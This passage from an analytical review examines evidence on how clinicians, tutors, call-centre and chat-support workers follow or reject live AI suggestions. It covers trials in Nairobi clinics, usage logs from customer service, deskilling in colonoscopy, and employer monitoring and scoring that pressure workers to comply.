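At first, clinicians often dismissed the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the software's last rating of at least one part of the record was red. This share began at 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts initially made almost no difference. By the end of the study, it had fallen to 20% among clinicians who saw alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

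The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Between the two periods, Penda made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds. It also began coaching clinicians who left many alerts unresolved, and sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved alerts with a ranking against colleagues. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but Penda made the changes close together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

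The ranking probably discouraged clinicians from disagreeing with the software. A clinician who rightly rejected a red alert still got a worse score, because the score counted only adherence. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. If any of the alerts they saw were wrong, these clinicians had either followed them or cleared them some other way.

Some of the red alerts were probably wrong. Among visits left in red over the diagnosis, including those where the alert stayed hidden, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 46%. In the other 54%, leaving the diagnosis unchanged looks defensible. The alerts were more accurate for treatment, with treatment errors in 68% of the visits left in red and 34% of those left in green. They did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was 29% in red and 31% in green.

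Clinicians who saw alerts also learned to avoid triggering them. The share of visits in which the software's first rating of some part was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the group that didn't see alerts. The clinicians who saw alerts may have become better at their work, better at writing what the software accepts, or both.

### Following good and bad advice

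A second trial at Penda comes closer than the others to measuring discrimination in live work. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The research team added no incentives for following the software. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged both the advice and the clinician's response. The counts from the trial's diagram of these alerts are arranged below.

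| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected unsafe advice nearly twice as often as safe advice. Counting partly followed alerts as followed, they followed 78% of the safe alerts and 60% of the unsafe ones, a discrimination of 18 percentage points. Because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, the true gap could be as small as 3 points or as large as 33. The result still suggests that these clinicians were judging some of the advice for themselves.

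The gap disappears if only full adherence counts, since clinicians fully followed about a fifth of the alerts in both groups. Most of the evidence for judgement therefore comes from the partial responses, which are ambiguous. A clinician who followed part of an unsafe recommendation may have chosen the harmless part, while one who followed part of a good recommendation may have had a sound objection to the rest or been in a hurry.

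The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases: 180 of the 195 responses that followed the advice fully, 86 of the 573 that followed it partly, and 18 of the 232 that rejected it. By this standard, the clinicians' main fault was relying too little on the advice. But the panel worked from records, while the clinician saw the patient in person and may have known, for instance, that the patient could not afford another test.

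An earlier version of the software, which ran only when the clinician clicked a button, gave more cause for concern about over-reliance. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final record. Clinicians had left 62% of all the notes unchanged, so they did not adopt everything the software produced. Some of the 67 may have matched what the clinician already intended, but harmful advice plainly didn't stand out to clinicians as advice to reject.

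These rates depend on who judges the advice. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's staff had audited 100 outputs of that earlier version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as the later review found, the audit would almost certainly have included some. Unless the audited cases were unusually easy, the two sets of reviewers must have judged harm differently.

The 2025 trial found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the software and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the software, but the result was still compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups, with one supplying 23% of the patients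 in the software group and 9% of those in the comparison group.

The panel did give higher ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness to the notes of clinicians who had the software. But the trial detected no improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. The comparison may understate the software's effect, because some clinicians without it had probably used it in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, a large reduction to expect when only 2% of treatments failed.

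### Suggested wording for tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help during live lessons. The trial ran from March to May 2024, so its language models are now old. It included 783 maths tutors who taught children aged roughly 8 to 12 by text chat. Half of the tutors, chosen at random, could press a button when a pupil made a mistake. The software then read the recent messages and suggested three replies, which the tutor could edit, regenerate or replace with ones that used a different teaching strategy.

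Pupils passed the short end-of-lesson test in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the button and 62% when the tutor did not. Among the tutors the company had rated lowest, the figures were 65% and 56%. Tutors with the button asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. End-of-year maths scores did not improve significantly, but pupils changed tutors so often that most had little exposure to the software.

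Tutors did not use the button much. Wang and colleagues counted just over 2,000 clicks in 2,014 sessions, and some of those were second clicks to try another strategy. They estimated that pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to pass when the tutor had access to the software, and 14 points more likely when the tutor used it. If access helped only in sessions where the tutor used the software, these estimates imply that tutors used it in about 29% (4/14) of sessions.

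Tutors used judgement in deciding when to ask for help, a choice the dispatchers in Copenhagen didn't have. It is less clear what tutors did with the replies, because we can't tell from a click whether the tutor sent the suggestion, rewrote it or dropped it. In interviews, some tutors said that the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils and needed simplifying, so at least those tutors were reading them before sending anything.

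### What drawing lots can establish

Because chance decides who sees the prompts, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the prompts or from something introduced with them, such as Penda's coaching. We can't draw that conclusion from simple usage records. But a better average outcome still doesn't prove independent judgement, since a tutor who pasted in every suggestion would also get better results if the suggestions were good.

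To test for judgement, a trial has to measure h and f, the shares of right and wrong prompts that workers follow, both with the prompts shown (h₁ and f₁) and with them hidden (h₀ and f₀). In the hidden condition, h₀ and f₀ are how often workers do what the prompt would have recommended anyway. Prompts help to the extent that h₁ exceeds h₀, and do harm to the extent that f₁ exceeds f₀. If workers use the software and still judge for themselves, h₁ − h₀ will be large and f₁ − f₀ will be close to zero.

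The Copenhagen trial gives the first difference, 93.1% minus 90.5%, but not the second. The 2025 trial in Nairobi gives h₁ and f₁, at 78% and 60% on the generous count, but not what clinicians would have done without the alerts. Some would have corrected their records anyway. When the alerts were hidden from clinicians in Korom and colleagues' study, 45% to 50% of visits began red and only 40% ended red.

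Blomberg and colleagues could have come close to the missing figure. They randomly showed dispatchers 2,122 false alerts and suppressed another 2,161, so they could have measured how far a false alert misled dispatchers by comparing how often each set of calls received a full response. They report the responses only for both sets combined. Even that comparison would have depended on which mistakes the software happened to make. Laboratory researchers can choose the mistakes, and have given physicians deliberately wrong advice about invented patients, which nobody could do to a dispatcher handling a real call.

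## Usage records from customer service

Software that suggests replies in customer-service chats logs what each worker sends. These logs can show how a worker's response to prompts changes over months, which most randomised trials don't track, though they can show the average effect of prompts. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used such logs to study a live assistant that a large American software company introduced mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Language models were much weaker then, so the study is better evidence of how workers adapt to suggestions than of how good suggestions are now.

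### Suggested replies in text chats

The company sells business software to small firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer questions about payroll, taxes and logins in chats that last about 40 minutes. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", along with links to technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, labelled by how each one ended and whether the worker was a top performer. The suggestions appeared only to the worker, who could send, edit or ignore them.

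The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom had access to the assistant during 1.2 million of the chats. Access raised the number of issues a worker resolved per hour by 15% on average. Managers decided who got access and when, so this estimate depends on comparing workers who had the assistant with colleagues who did not yet have it. In a small pilot that assigned access at random, the 22 workers with the assistant also became faster.

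The developer counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. On this measure, mean adherence was 38%, and the middle half of workers' monthly rates ran from 23% to 50%. Rates varied about as much within teams as across the company, so managers' enthusiasm or scepticism doesn't explain the spread.

The measure can be too high or too low, because it counts workers who were about to type "Happy to help" anyway and misses those who take the diagnosis from a suggestion but put it in different words.

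### Why adherence rose

Workers with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Both rates then rose, but the senior workers' rate rose faster, and the two converged within five months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar rise when they compared workers only with their own earlier rates, so the rise was not only because sceptical workers left.

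They consider two explanations. Workers may have learned that the suggestions were valuable, or they may have begun to over-rely on them.

The link between adherence and productivity gives some support to the first explanation. The fifth of workers with the highest adherence in their first month gained 0.43 resolved issues per hour, about twice the 0.21 gained by the lowest fifth. But workers chose how many suggestions to follow. Those who followed the most may have had chats that happened to suit the assistant, or may have been improving quickly for other reasons. The analysis compares each worker with their own past, which removes lasting differences in speed between workers but doesn't rule out either of these possibilities.

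Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if selection were the only explanation, workers with low adherence would have had good reason to keep it low, but their adherence rose. This suggests that they came to see some benefit in the suggestions, though the benefit could have been less effort rather than better replies. Adherence would also rise if workers had simply stopped checking the suggestions.

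The main reason to suspect over-reliance is how the most skilled workers responded to the assistant. It didn't increase the number of issues they resolved per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Yet their adherence to its suggestions rose as fast as everyone else's. If workers had only been learning how useful the suggestions were, the best workers should have had less reason than others to follow more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that top workers may stop writing their own best replies when the assistant offers adequate ones. This would also make the assistant worse in the long run, because its developer trains it on what top workers write.

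Following an adequate suggestion might still have benefited these workers financially. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay, and bonus targets usually covered chats per hour and the share of problems resolved. With the assistant, the top workers handled slightly more chats per hour but resolved a smaller share of problems.

Quality can also fall for reasons other than bad suggestions. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in early 2024. About half of them received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Ratings fell among the fifth of workers whom customers had previously rated highest, even though they used suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated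 fifth.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the top workers' routine. These workers handled several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly late in a chat, after the assistant had made most of its suggestions. The evidence for the extra time away is fairly weak (p < 0.1 for the chat as a whole), but such a distraction could lower quality even if every suggestion were right.

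Some of the decline may also be regression to the mean. Ni and colleagues chose the top fifth from four weeks of ratings, so it probably included workers who had been lucky and would have scored lower in the next four weeks anyway. Their published regressions list no separate time trend for each fifth that would remove this effect. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth, 0.81 points on a five-point scale, also almost equals that group's simple before-and-after rise of 0.80. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no strong sign of regression to the mean in issues resolved per hour, but that check doesn't cover customer satisfaction. The decline in top workers' quality is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance at either company.

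The rise in adherence could also have come partly from how the developer counted it. The developer counted typing something similar to a suggestion as following it, so workers who had learned the assistant's phrases would score higher even if they no longer looked at the suggestions. Workers' writing did change after they got access to the assistant, and the least and most skilled workers began to write more alike.

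Better suggestions could also have raised adherence, since the developer updated the assistant as often as once a month. But workers who joined later, and so started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined earlier. This makes a large improvement in the suggestions less likely.

At Alibaba, use of the assistant also rose during the four-week trial. Workers sent more and more suggestions unedited, while the share they edited first stayed about the same. Over the whole trial, they sent an unedited suggestion in 17.1% of chats and used only edited ones in another 4.4%. Either growing trust or declining scrutiny could explain the increase in unedited suggestions.

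If workers check less when they are busy, they should use more of the assistant's suggestions as their workload rises. Alibaba surveyed workers five months after the trial, and 67% of the 834 who replied said they tended to follow the assistant at peak times or when their workload was high. But in the trial's logs, the chance of using a suggestion fell by 0.6 percentage points for each additional chat a worker was handling at once. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could match the answers to the logs, and the workers may have been thinking of busy days rather than the number of chats open at one moment. Still, workers' reports of when they rely on the software are not a safe substitute for the logs.

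### Working through an outage

At the American company, workers with two months' experience and the assistant performed at least as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The newer workers may have learned faster, or they may just have been sending good text that they could not have written. Telling these apart requires measuring how they perform once they no longer have the assistant.

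Software failures sometimes stopped the assistant from making suggestions. On 10 September 2020, an engineer running a load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from its normal 30% to 40% to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified the largest outages and compared the length of chats during them with that of chats before workers had the assistant.

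When the assistant was working, chats became 10% to 15% shorter soon after a worker gained access. During outages, when no suggestions appeared, workers who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they were. This gain was concentrated among the third of workers who had followed the most suggestions in their first month. The third who had followed the fewest showed no gain during outages, even after long access.

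Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that workers learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. For instance, if a suggested question reveals the fault, the worker can ask it next time without help.

The result is encouraging, but the estimates are noisy. Chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before workers had the assistant, a larger improvement than when it was working. Learning alone can hardly explain this, because the same workers should do at least as well with the suggestions as without them. The chats during outages were probably different in some way, perhaps simpler. Outages were rare and did not happen at random. They also didn't always cut off every worker, so some chats counted as outage chats may have had suggestions.

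Comparing workers who followed many suggestions with those who followed few has the same selection problem as before. People who are keen to learn may both try more suggestions and improve more on their own. Chat length was also the only outcome available for individual chats, so the analysis cannot show whether the workers still solved the customers' problems.

Even if the workers became more skilled, the outages don't show how they used that skill when suggestions were available. Someone who knows the usual cause of a payroll error is better able to reject a wrong suggestion about it. But workers get no suggestions during an outage, so their work then can't show whether they would have rejected wrong ones.

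### Endoscopists without their AI

Doctors in Poland seem to have got worse at working without AI prompts. During a colonoscopy, the AI flags possible polyps in video from a camera inside the bowel, so its prompts come from images rather than conversation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed when it was off.

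The research took place at four centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared those non-AI colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the AI was introduced. The two groups included 1,443 patients in total, all examined without AI.

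Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decline. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Unlike chat length, the detection rate comes close to measuring the quality of the work. But the study compares two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have contributed. For this reason, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was to blame. The centres' workload might have changed, for example, or the kinds of patients they saw. Similar figures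 from centres that had not adopted AI would help to rule out such explanations.

If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have got used to searching the screen less actively and carried that habit into examinations without AI, rather than lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A habit might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, but it would be no better for the patients examined in the meantime.

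### Prompts that teach and prompts that replace practice

Both studies found a change within about three months, so the length of exposure doesn't explain why one group seemed to improve and the other to decline. The prompts may be part of the reason. A suggested reply contains words and steps that a worker can reuse, whereas a mark on a polyp teaches a doctor little about how to find the next one. The software takes over the task of finding polyps, which is the skill the doctor needs when the software is off. The doctor still gets practice at deciding whether a marked spot is really a polyp.

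The two jobs also differ in how soon workers learn of their mistakes. A chat worker who sends a bad suggestion may get a complaint within a minute, while a doctor who overlooks an adenoma will usually see nothing wrong, and the patient may not find out for years. If, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, people check less as long as they see no bad results, vigilance should fall more in the endoscopy room.

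How much people already know matters too. Most of the gains from the chat assistant went to new and less skilled workers, who had the most to learn, while Reiss describes the doctors as experienced. Chats became 15% shorter on the topics a worker had handled least often, but only 10% shorter on the most familiar ones. This is a good reason to prompt people about unfamiliar problems, but workers also know the least about those problems, so wrong suggestions may be hardest to spot there.

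Whether workers learn from a prompt may also depend on when it appears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which students benefited from trying maths problems before they saw a language model's answers, and other research in which people learned less about a route from GPS directions than from a map. A suggested reply that appears before the worker has thought about the problem seems more like GPS directions. If the outage result is right, workers learned from such replies anyway, perhaps because they still had to decide whether to send each one and deal with the customer's response.

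The same assistant could teach one skill while replacing practice at another. A worker might learn which questions to ask a customer but stop looking up the tax rules. Chat length would probably not reveal this, because a worker who gives a wrong tax rule from memory finishes quickly. A company could test for it by switching off the assistant during randomly chosen shifts and having experts grade the workers' answers.

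### Why logs cannot reveal discrimination

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' logs record whether a worker followed a suggestion but not whether the suggestion was right, so they measure adherence but not discrimination. They cannot show which of the two explanations for rising adherence is correct. Suppose a worker sees 1,000 suggestions, 800 of them right, and follows 300 of the 1,000. Some months later, the worker follows 450 out of another 1,000 of the same quality. Two very different changes could each produce this rise.

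| | Right suggestions followed, of 800 | Wrong suggestions followed, of 200 | Total followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 280 (35%) | 20 (10%) | 300 | 25 points |
| Later, if the worker has learned their value | 440 (55%) | 10 (5%) | 450 | 50 points |
| Later, if the worker over-relies on them | 360 (45%) | 90 (45%) | 450 | 0 points |

Productivity figures can't tell the two apart either, because the worker follows more right suggestions than before in both cases.

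Under-reliance is also harder to identify in chats, because a customer's question can have many good answers. Unlike a dispatcher who ignores a true alert and may miss a cardiac arrest, a chat worker may ignore a good suggestion and write something just as good, so low adherence to correct suggestions is not necessarily under-reliance.

Ni and colleagues also estimated whether each suggestion was right. Alibaba's workers record the kind of problem, such as a refund or an exchange, at the end of every chat. Ni and colleagues used keywords to identify the kind of problem the assistant had suggested, then checked whether it matched the worker's record. The top-rated fifth of workers used suggestions in 19.7% of chats where the two matched and 15.5% where they didn't. For the lowest-rated fifth, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%.

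If a match meant the suggestion was right, discrimination would be only about 4 percentage points in both groups. Among Penda's clinicians, it was 18 points when partly followed alerts counted as followed. Ni and colleagues emphasise that workers in every group used matching suggestions more often, and they find little support for over-reliance as an explanation for the lower quality of top workers. Their conclusion about over-reliance is reasonable, since the top workers used fewer suggestions of both kinds. But it doesn't show that workers in general were good at spotting wrong suggestions, because the lowest-rated fifth used mismatched suggestions 92% as often as matched ones.

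The proxy is also too rough to settle the matter. It counts a harmless "How may I help you?" as a mismatch unless the customer is making contact for the first time, which could make workers look less discerning than they are. The proxy could also make them look more discerning, because a worker who accepts a wrong diagnosis may record it at the end of the chat, and the suggestion then counts as a match. A suggestion can also name the right kind of problem but propose the wrong solution.

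On voice calls, even adherence is harder to measure, because the worker speaks instead of sending text. The software would have to compare a transcript with the suggestion on the screen. Studies of voice assistants often measure other things. Qiu and colleagues highlight how fast SalesCopilot responds and how many questions it detects, while the University of St. Gallen (2026) examined where an assistant helps on live calls and how workers experience that help. Cisco's Webex software lets workers give a suggestion a thumbs up or thumbs down, but this records whether they found it helpful, and someone who believes a wrong suggestion may well give it a thumbs up.

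Results from chats may not carry over to phone calls. The top and bottom fifths of Alibaba's workers took an average of 6 to 8 seconds to decide about a suggestion. A chat customer would hardly notice that delay, but on the phone it is an awkward silence, so workers on calls may check suggestions less or ignore more of them.

Companies that keep both the suggestions and the conversations could measure how well workers tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Experts would grade a random sample of suggestions without knowing which ones the workers followed. This would be slow if wrong suggestions are rare. If 5% are wrong, the experts would have to grade about 2,000 to find 100 wrong ones.

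## What prompted workers report

Adherence averaged 38% in logs of customer chats, but the logs could not show why a worker sent one suggestion and dropped the next, which workers themselves can explain. They may have had no time to read a prompt, or they may have thought it was wrong and followed it anyway because a manager would notice if they didn't. A worker who follows a prompt under that pressure looks the same in a log as one who agrees with it, although the two cases need different remedies.

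### Angry callers and calm ones

The University of St. Gallen's *Helping Agents Handle Challenging Calls in Contact Centers* (2026), one of the fuller accounts of prompts on voice calls, combines interviews with two experiments. Twelve workers at a bank and a health insurer each took two scripted calls in the software they used every day. An actor played a friendly customer on one call and an angry customer on the other, and the workers knew this. A live assistant listened and displayed facts from a knowledge base built for the worker's company. After the second call, the researchers interviewed each worker for 20 to 40 minutes.

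The Swiss company Spitch supplied the assistant and hosts the paper on its website. The researchers say they did the design, analysis and interpretation themselves. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, supported the work. Vendors have more reason to host favourable papers than unfavourable ones, though this one includes many complaints about prompts.

Workers liked being able to answer without putting the customer on hold. One described having "a little blackout" on hard calls, when a prompt could help them resume the conversation. Most wanted the software to supply facts while they handled the customer's feelings themselves.

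In the online experiment, 103 people handled a scripted service case with a friendly or an angry customer, and with prompts on or off. Prompts improved performance and reduced the mental load and anxiety people reported when the customer was angry, but made no reliable difference when the customer was friendly. The laboratory experiment had 91 participants and used only the angry customer. Participants with prompts performed better and finished sooner. Their pupils were less dilated and their skin conductance was lower, which are signs of less mental effort and stress. The paper's table of results gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

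In interviews, however, some workers said the prompts became one more thing to cope with on the angry call. One had "no time at all to read the text" while listening to the customer. Another could barely keep up with the bullet points on that call but skimmed them comfortably on the friendly one. The researchers attribute both the experimental result and these accounts to limited working memory, even though the prompts reduced the load in the experiments and added to it in the accounts.

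Both could be true, because a prompt saves effort for someone who would otherwise have to search for the answer but only gives an experienced worker who already knows it more to read. The amount of text matters too, and one worker wanted only "one and a half bullet points". The twelve had just one session with the assistant, so some of the strain may have come from using something new.

If the experiments are right, prompts help most on the calls where workers have the least attention left to check them. The researchers suggest switching the assistant on for queues likely to be difficult, or when the caller's voice indicates pressure, instead of running it on every call. That would concentrate prompts on the calls where Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account predicts the most over-reliance. The experiments do not test that prediction, because the researchers varied whether prompts appeared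 but not whether they were correct.

The two newest workers were the most enthusiastic, which fits the large gains among new workers in customer chats. A senior colleague warned that someone just starting "says whatever comes up", so the information would have to be completely correct. But she also said that being able to rely on what popped up would make her more confident, so part of what she valued in the assistant was not having to check it.

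Workers also complained about repetition. When the same suggestion kept coming back, they stopped reading the prompts or wasted attention looking for anything new. Ancker and colleagues described a similar desensitisation in clinicians, but here a repeated prompt can also hide a new one that matters.

### What it takes to reject a prompt

The workers at the Chinese power company who ignored the software's labels for customers' emotions could do so without consequences, because the labels did not require a response.

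The same software also filled in forms, and workers could not simply ignore what it entered. A team leader told Qin and colleagues that there would be "many errors" if workers accepted the default entries. To correct an address, a worker had to go back through the same pop-up window that had supplied it. The software also used the address to choose a power supply unit, which affected where the job went next, so a wrong address could misdirect the job.

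Call summaries also needed editing, because the software wrote long descriptions in ordinary language and the company expected set terms. The team leader said it might have been quicker to type the summary from scratch.

These workers say they exercise independent judgement and that this takes them extra time. On a busy day, they would have good reason to accept a default they doubted. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse logs, so their study cannot show how often workers did this. Several of the researchers work for the power company, and the interviews took place at work, which may have encouraged people to describe themselves as careful.

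Suggested wording also takes effort to use. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) describes a study of 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore, who offer emotional support but are not clinicians. Each chatted by text for about half an hour with a language model playing a distressed client. After every client message, the software offered the supporter three replies: an open question, an expression of empathy, and reassurance or guidance.

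Nine of the twelve used the suggestions, with an average adoption rate of 29%. They edited a suggestion 21 times, combined several 9 times and sent one as written only 6 times. Some said the suggestions gave them confidence when they were unsure how to go on, and one thought some were better than what they would have typed.

Four supporters said the suggestions did not fit the conversation closely enough, and three found them generic. Three said the suggestions often came too late, sometimes after the supporter had already sent a reply. One worried that telling a client "you are not alone" too early could make the client dependent. Supporters also had graphs of the client's emotional state, but half of them barely used the graphs and preferred to read the messages.

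Editing a suggestion is better evidence of judgement than copying it, because people have to read what they edit. But editing doesn't prove that they would have caught a harmful suggestion, since someone can improve the tone of a reply and keep its bad advice. One supporter sent suggestions unedited when unsure how to reply, which is also when a person is least able to judge them.

### Suggestions and orders

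In the cases so far, rejecting a prompt took workers some effort. Employers can also penalize workers for doing so. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes customer-service workers in India whose software suggested solutions during calls and prompted them to slow down or speak more quietly. Some employers made clear that these prompts were only suggestions. Others expected workers to follow them except, perhaps, in extreme circumstances.

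Workers under both policies remembered prompts that they had judged to be wrong. Those allowed to use their own judgement felt more in control of the quality of their service. The others might recognise that a prompt was wrong and still have to follow it. Training these workers to spot errors would not help, because they have no bias to correct. The same is true of a dispatcher who heeds a false alert for fear of blame. The research predates today's language models, but employers still have to choose between the two policies.

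Salaam, in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, told US senators that workers could also face discipline for following the scripts in live feedback tools, which often recommended wrong solutions that might break company policy. Salaam wrote as an officer of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in the matter, and relayed members' reports rather than a count of such cases.

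In 2023 the union also surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members, with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most said automated feedback worsened their stress, and similar shares said it did not make their work easier or improve customer service. But tools for finding product and customer information were associated with higher job satisfaction. Like the bank and insurance workers in the St. Gallen interviews, these workers seem to object less to software that supplies facts than to software that directs their behaviour.

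The two penalties pull in opposite directions, and the rule for heeding alerts can include both. Let s be what a worker loses in score or pay by refusing a prompt, and E the punishment for following a wrong one. As before, B is the gain from following a right prompt and C the loss from following a wrong one. Leaving out the other personal costs, following the prompt is better for the worker when

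p > (C + E − s)/(B + C + E)

Suppose B is 1 and C is 3, and a worker thinks that a prompt has a 40% chance of being right.

| Employer's policy | Threshold for following | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 3/4 = 75% | Refuses |
| Penalty for refusing (s = 2) | 1/4 = 25% | Follows |
| Both penalties (s = 2, E = 2) | 3/6 = 50% | Refuses |

The worker's opinion of the prompt is the same in all three rows. In practice, the second penalty, E, is likely to be weaker than it looks. Software can count every refusal, but a worker who follows a wrong prompt is punished only if somebody finds out, so the expected penalty is E multiplied by the chance of discovery.

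Employers can discourage independent judgement even without a rule about prompts. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 workers at BT and Teleperformance in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. The interviews dealt more with monitoring and fixed procedures than with live assistants. One BT worker knew nearly all the company's procedures but still had to go through scripts, which made calls longer even though managers wanted them shorter. A worker in Greece said the job was to "please the system" rather than to help the caller.

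Time targets had a similar effect. A BT worker described an older colleague who listened to the customer before starting on the work. This took longer, and managers eventually pushed him out of the company. A worker needs to listen first to notice that a prompt doesn't fit the call.

The pressure from targets depended heavily on the supervisor. Some managers were lenient about the statistics, while others used them against particular people. Many of the BT interviewees belonged to a union, and the researchers found some participants through union contacts, so people with grievances may be overrepresented.

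Some workers in Greece also got around the software by putting heavy objects on their keyboards, or moving the mouse every few minutes, to look active while they were away from their desks. Workers could game a target for following prompts just as easily, by clicking to accept a prompt and then telling the customer something else. The log would then overstate how often they had followed the prompts.

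### Scores after the call

A wrong prompt during a call can mislead the customer, while a wrong score afterwards comes too late to change what anyone said and instead harms the worker. But a worker who expects to be scored has a reason to handle the next call in whatever way will earn a good score.

Employers often introduce monitoring and coaching together. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023) describes them as parts of the same wave of new technology, and Salaam names products that give workers live feedback while sending flags to their managers. In India, some employers used the software's feedback only for coaching, so workers could adopt what made sense. Others used it directly in performance evaluations, which often left out the context that explained why a worker had acted differently.

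*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of respondents had their voices recorded constantly, typically with software that rates the sentiment of a conversation. Union representatives from eight call centres said in interviews that the resulting scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Britain has no law specific to AI, whereas the EU restricts software that infers workers' emotions.

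Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation. Suppliers and managers usually assured them that the software analysed only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that tone or accent might count too. Workers who don't know the criteria can't tell when it is safe to depart from a prompt, so the cautious choice is to follow every one.

Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software where workers could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This finding concerns how fair the scoring felt, and it is unknown whether those workers also rejected more wrong prompts. The threshold above suggests that they should, because a penalty is smaller if the worker can get it reversed.

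In a dispute in October 2026, a company and its staff described the same scoring differently. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) describes an OpenAI system used at a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores. *The Guardian* had reported the scoring a few days earlier, based on the account of a whistleblower who called it "oppressive and dystopian". A member of staff said that it created distrust, and contrasted it with the old practice of occasionally listening in.

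The company replied that reviewing every conversation helped it keep standards consistent and coach its staff. It had received no formal complaints, and a recent staff survey contained no negative comments about the system. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) says the monitoring had been in place for only a couple of months and covered dozens of people. Few employees would file a grievance that quickly, especially about a system that helps managers assess them. A few anonymous remarks also can't show what most staff think.

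Neither outlet describes prompts during the calls, so the case is evidence of pressure on workers but not of how people respond to live advice. That pressure could still affect judgement. For instance, if one of the criteria rewarded a set phrase, a worker might use it with a bereaved caller even though it was unsuitable.

Call records can also make a single mistake more harmful to the worker who made it. Sean O'Brady of McMaster University, one of Doellgast's co-authors, told Isaacs (2026, *Angry callers, complex calls*) that managers can now search AI-written transcripts for every error by a worker they want to dismiss. Even top performers make some errors. A worker who overrides a prompt and turns out to be wrong therefore leaves evidence that a manager can find months later. This increases D, the extra blame for ignoring a prompt that was right.

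Some employers have accepted limits. O'Brady mentions a union agreement that forbids keyword searches of calls, and workplaces in Germany and Italy that may monitor teams but not individuals. Monitoring a team would let a company see how often its workers follow prompts without penalizing a worker for any one refusal. Such protections are far from universal in the United States. Workers without a union have no union contract to provide them, and Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that 62.1% of 1,634 union members surveyed in 2025 said that their contract had no provision on automated management and surveillance, or did not know of one.

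### Mistakes that workers do not notice

Workers can explain why they ignored a label, how they got around a target or what they feared would happen if they refused, but they cannot report that a prompt was wrong if they believed it was right.

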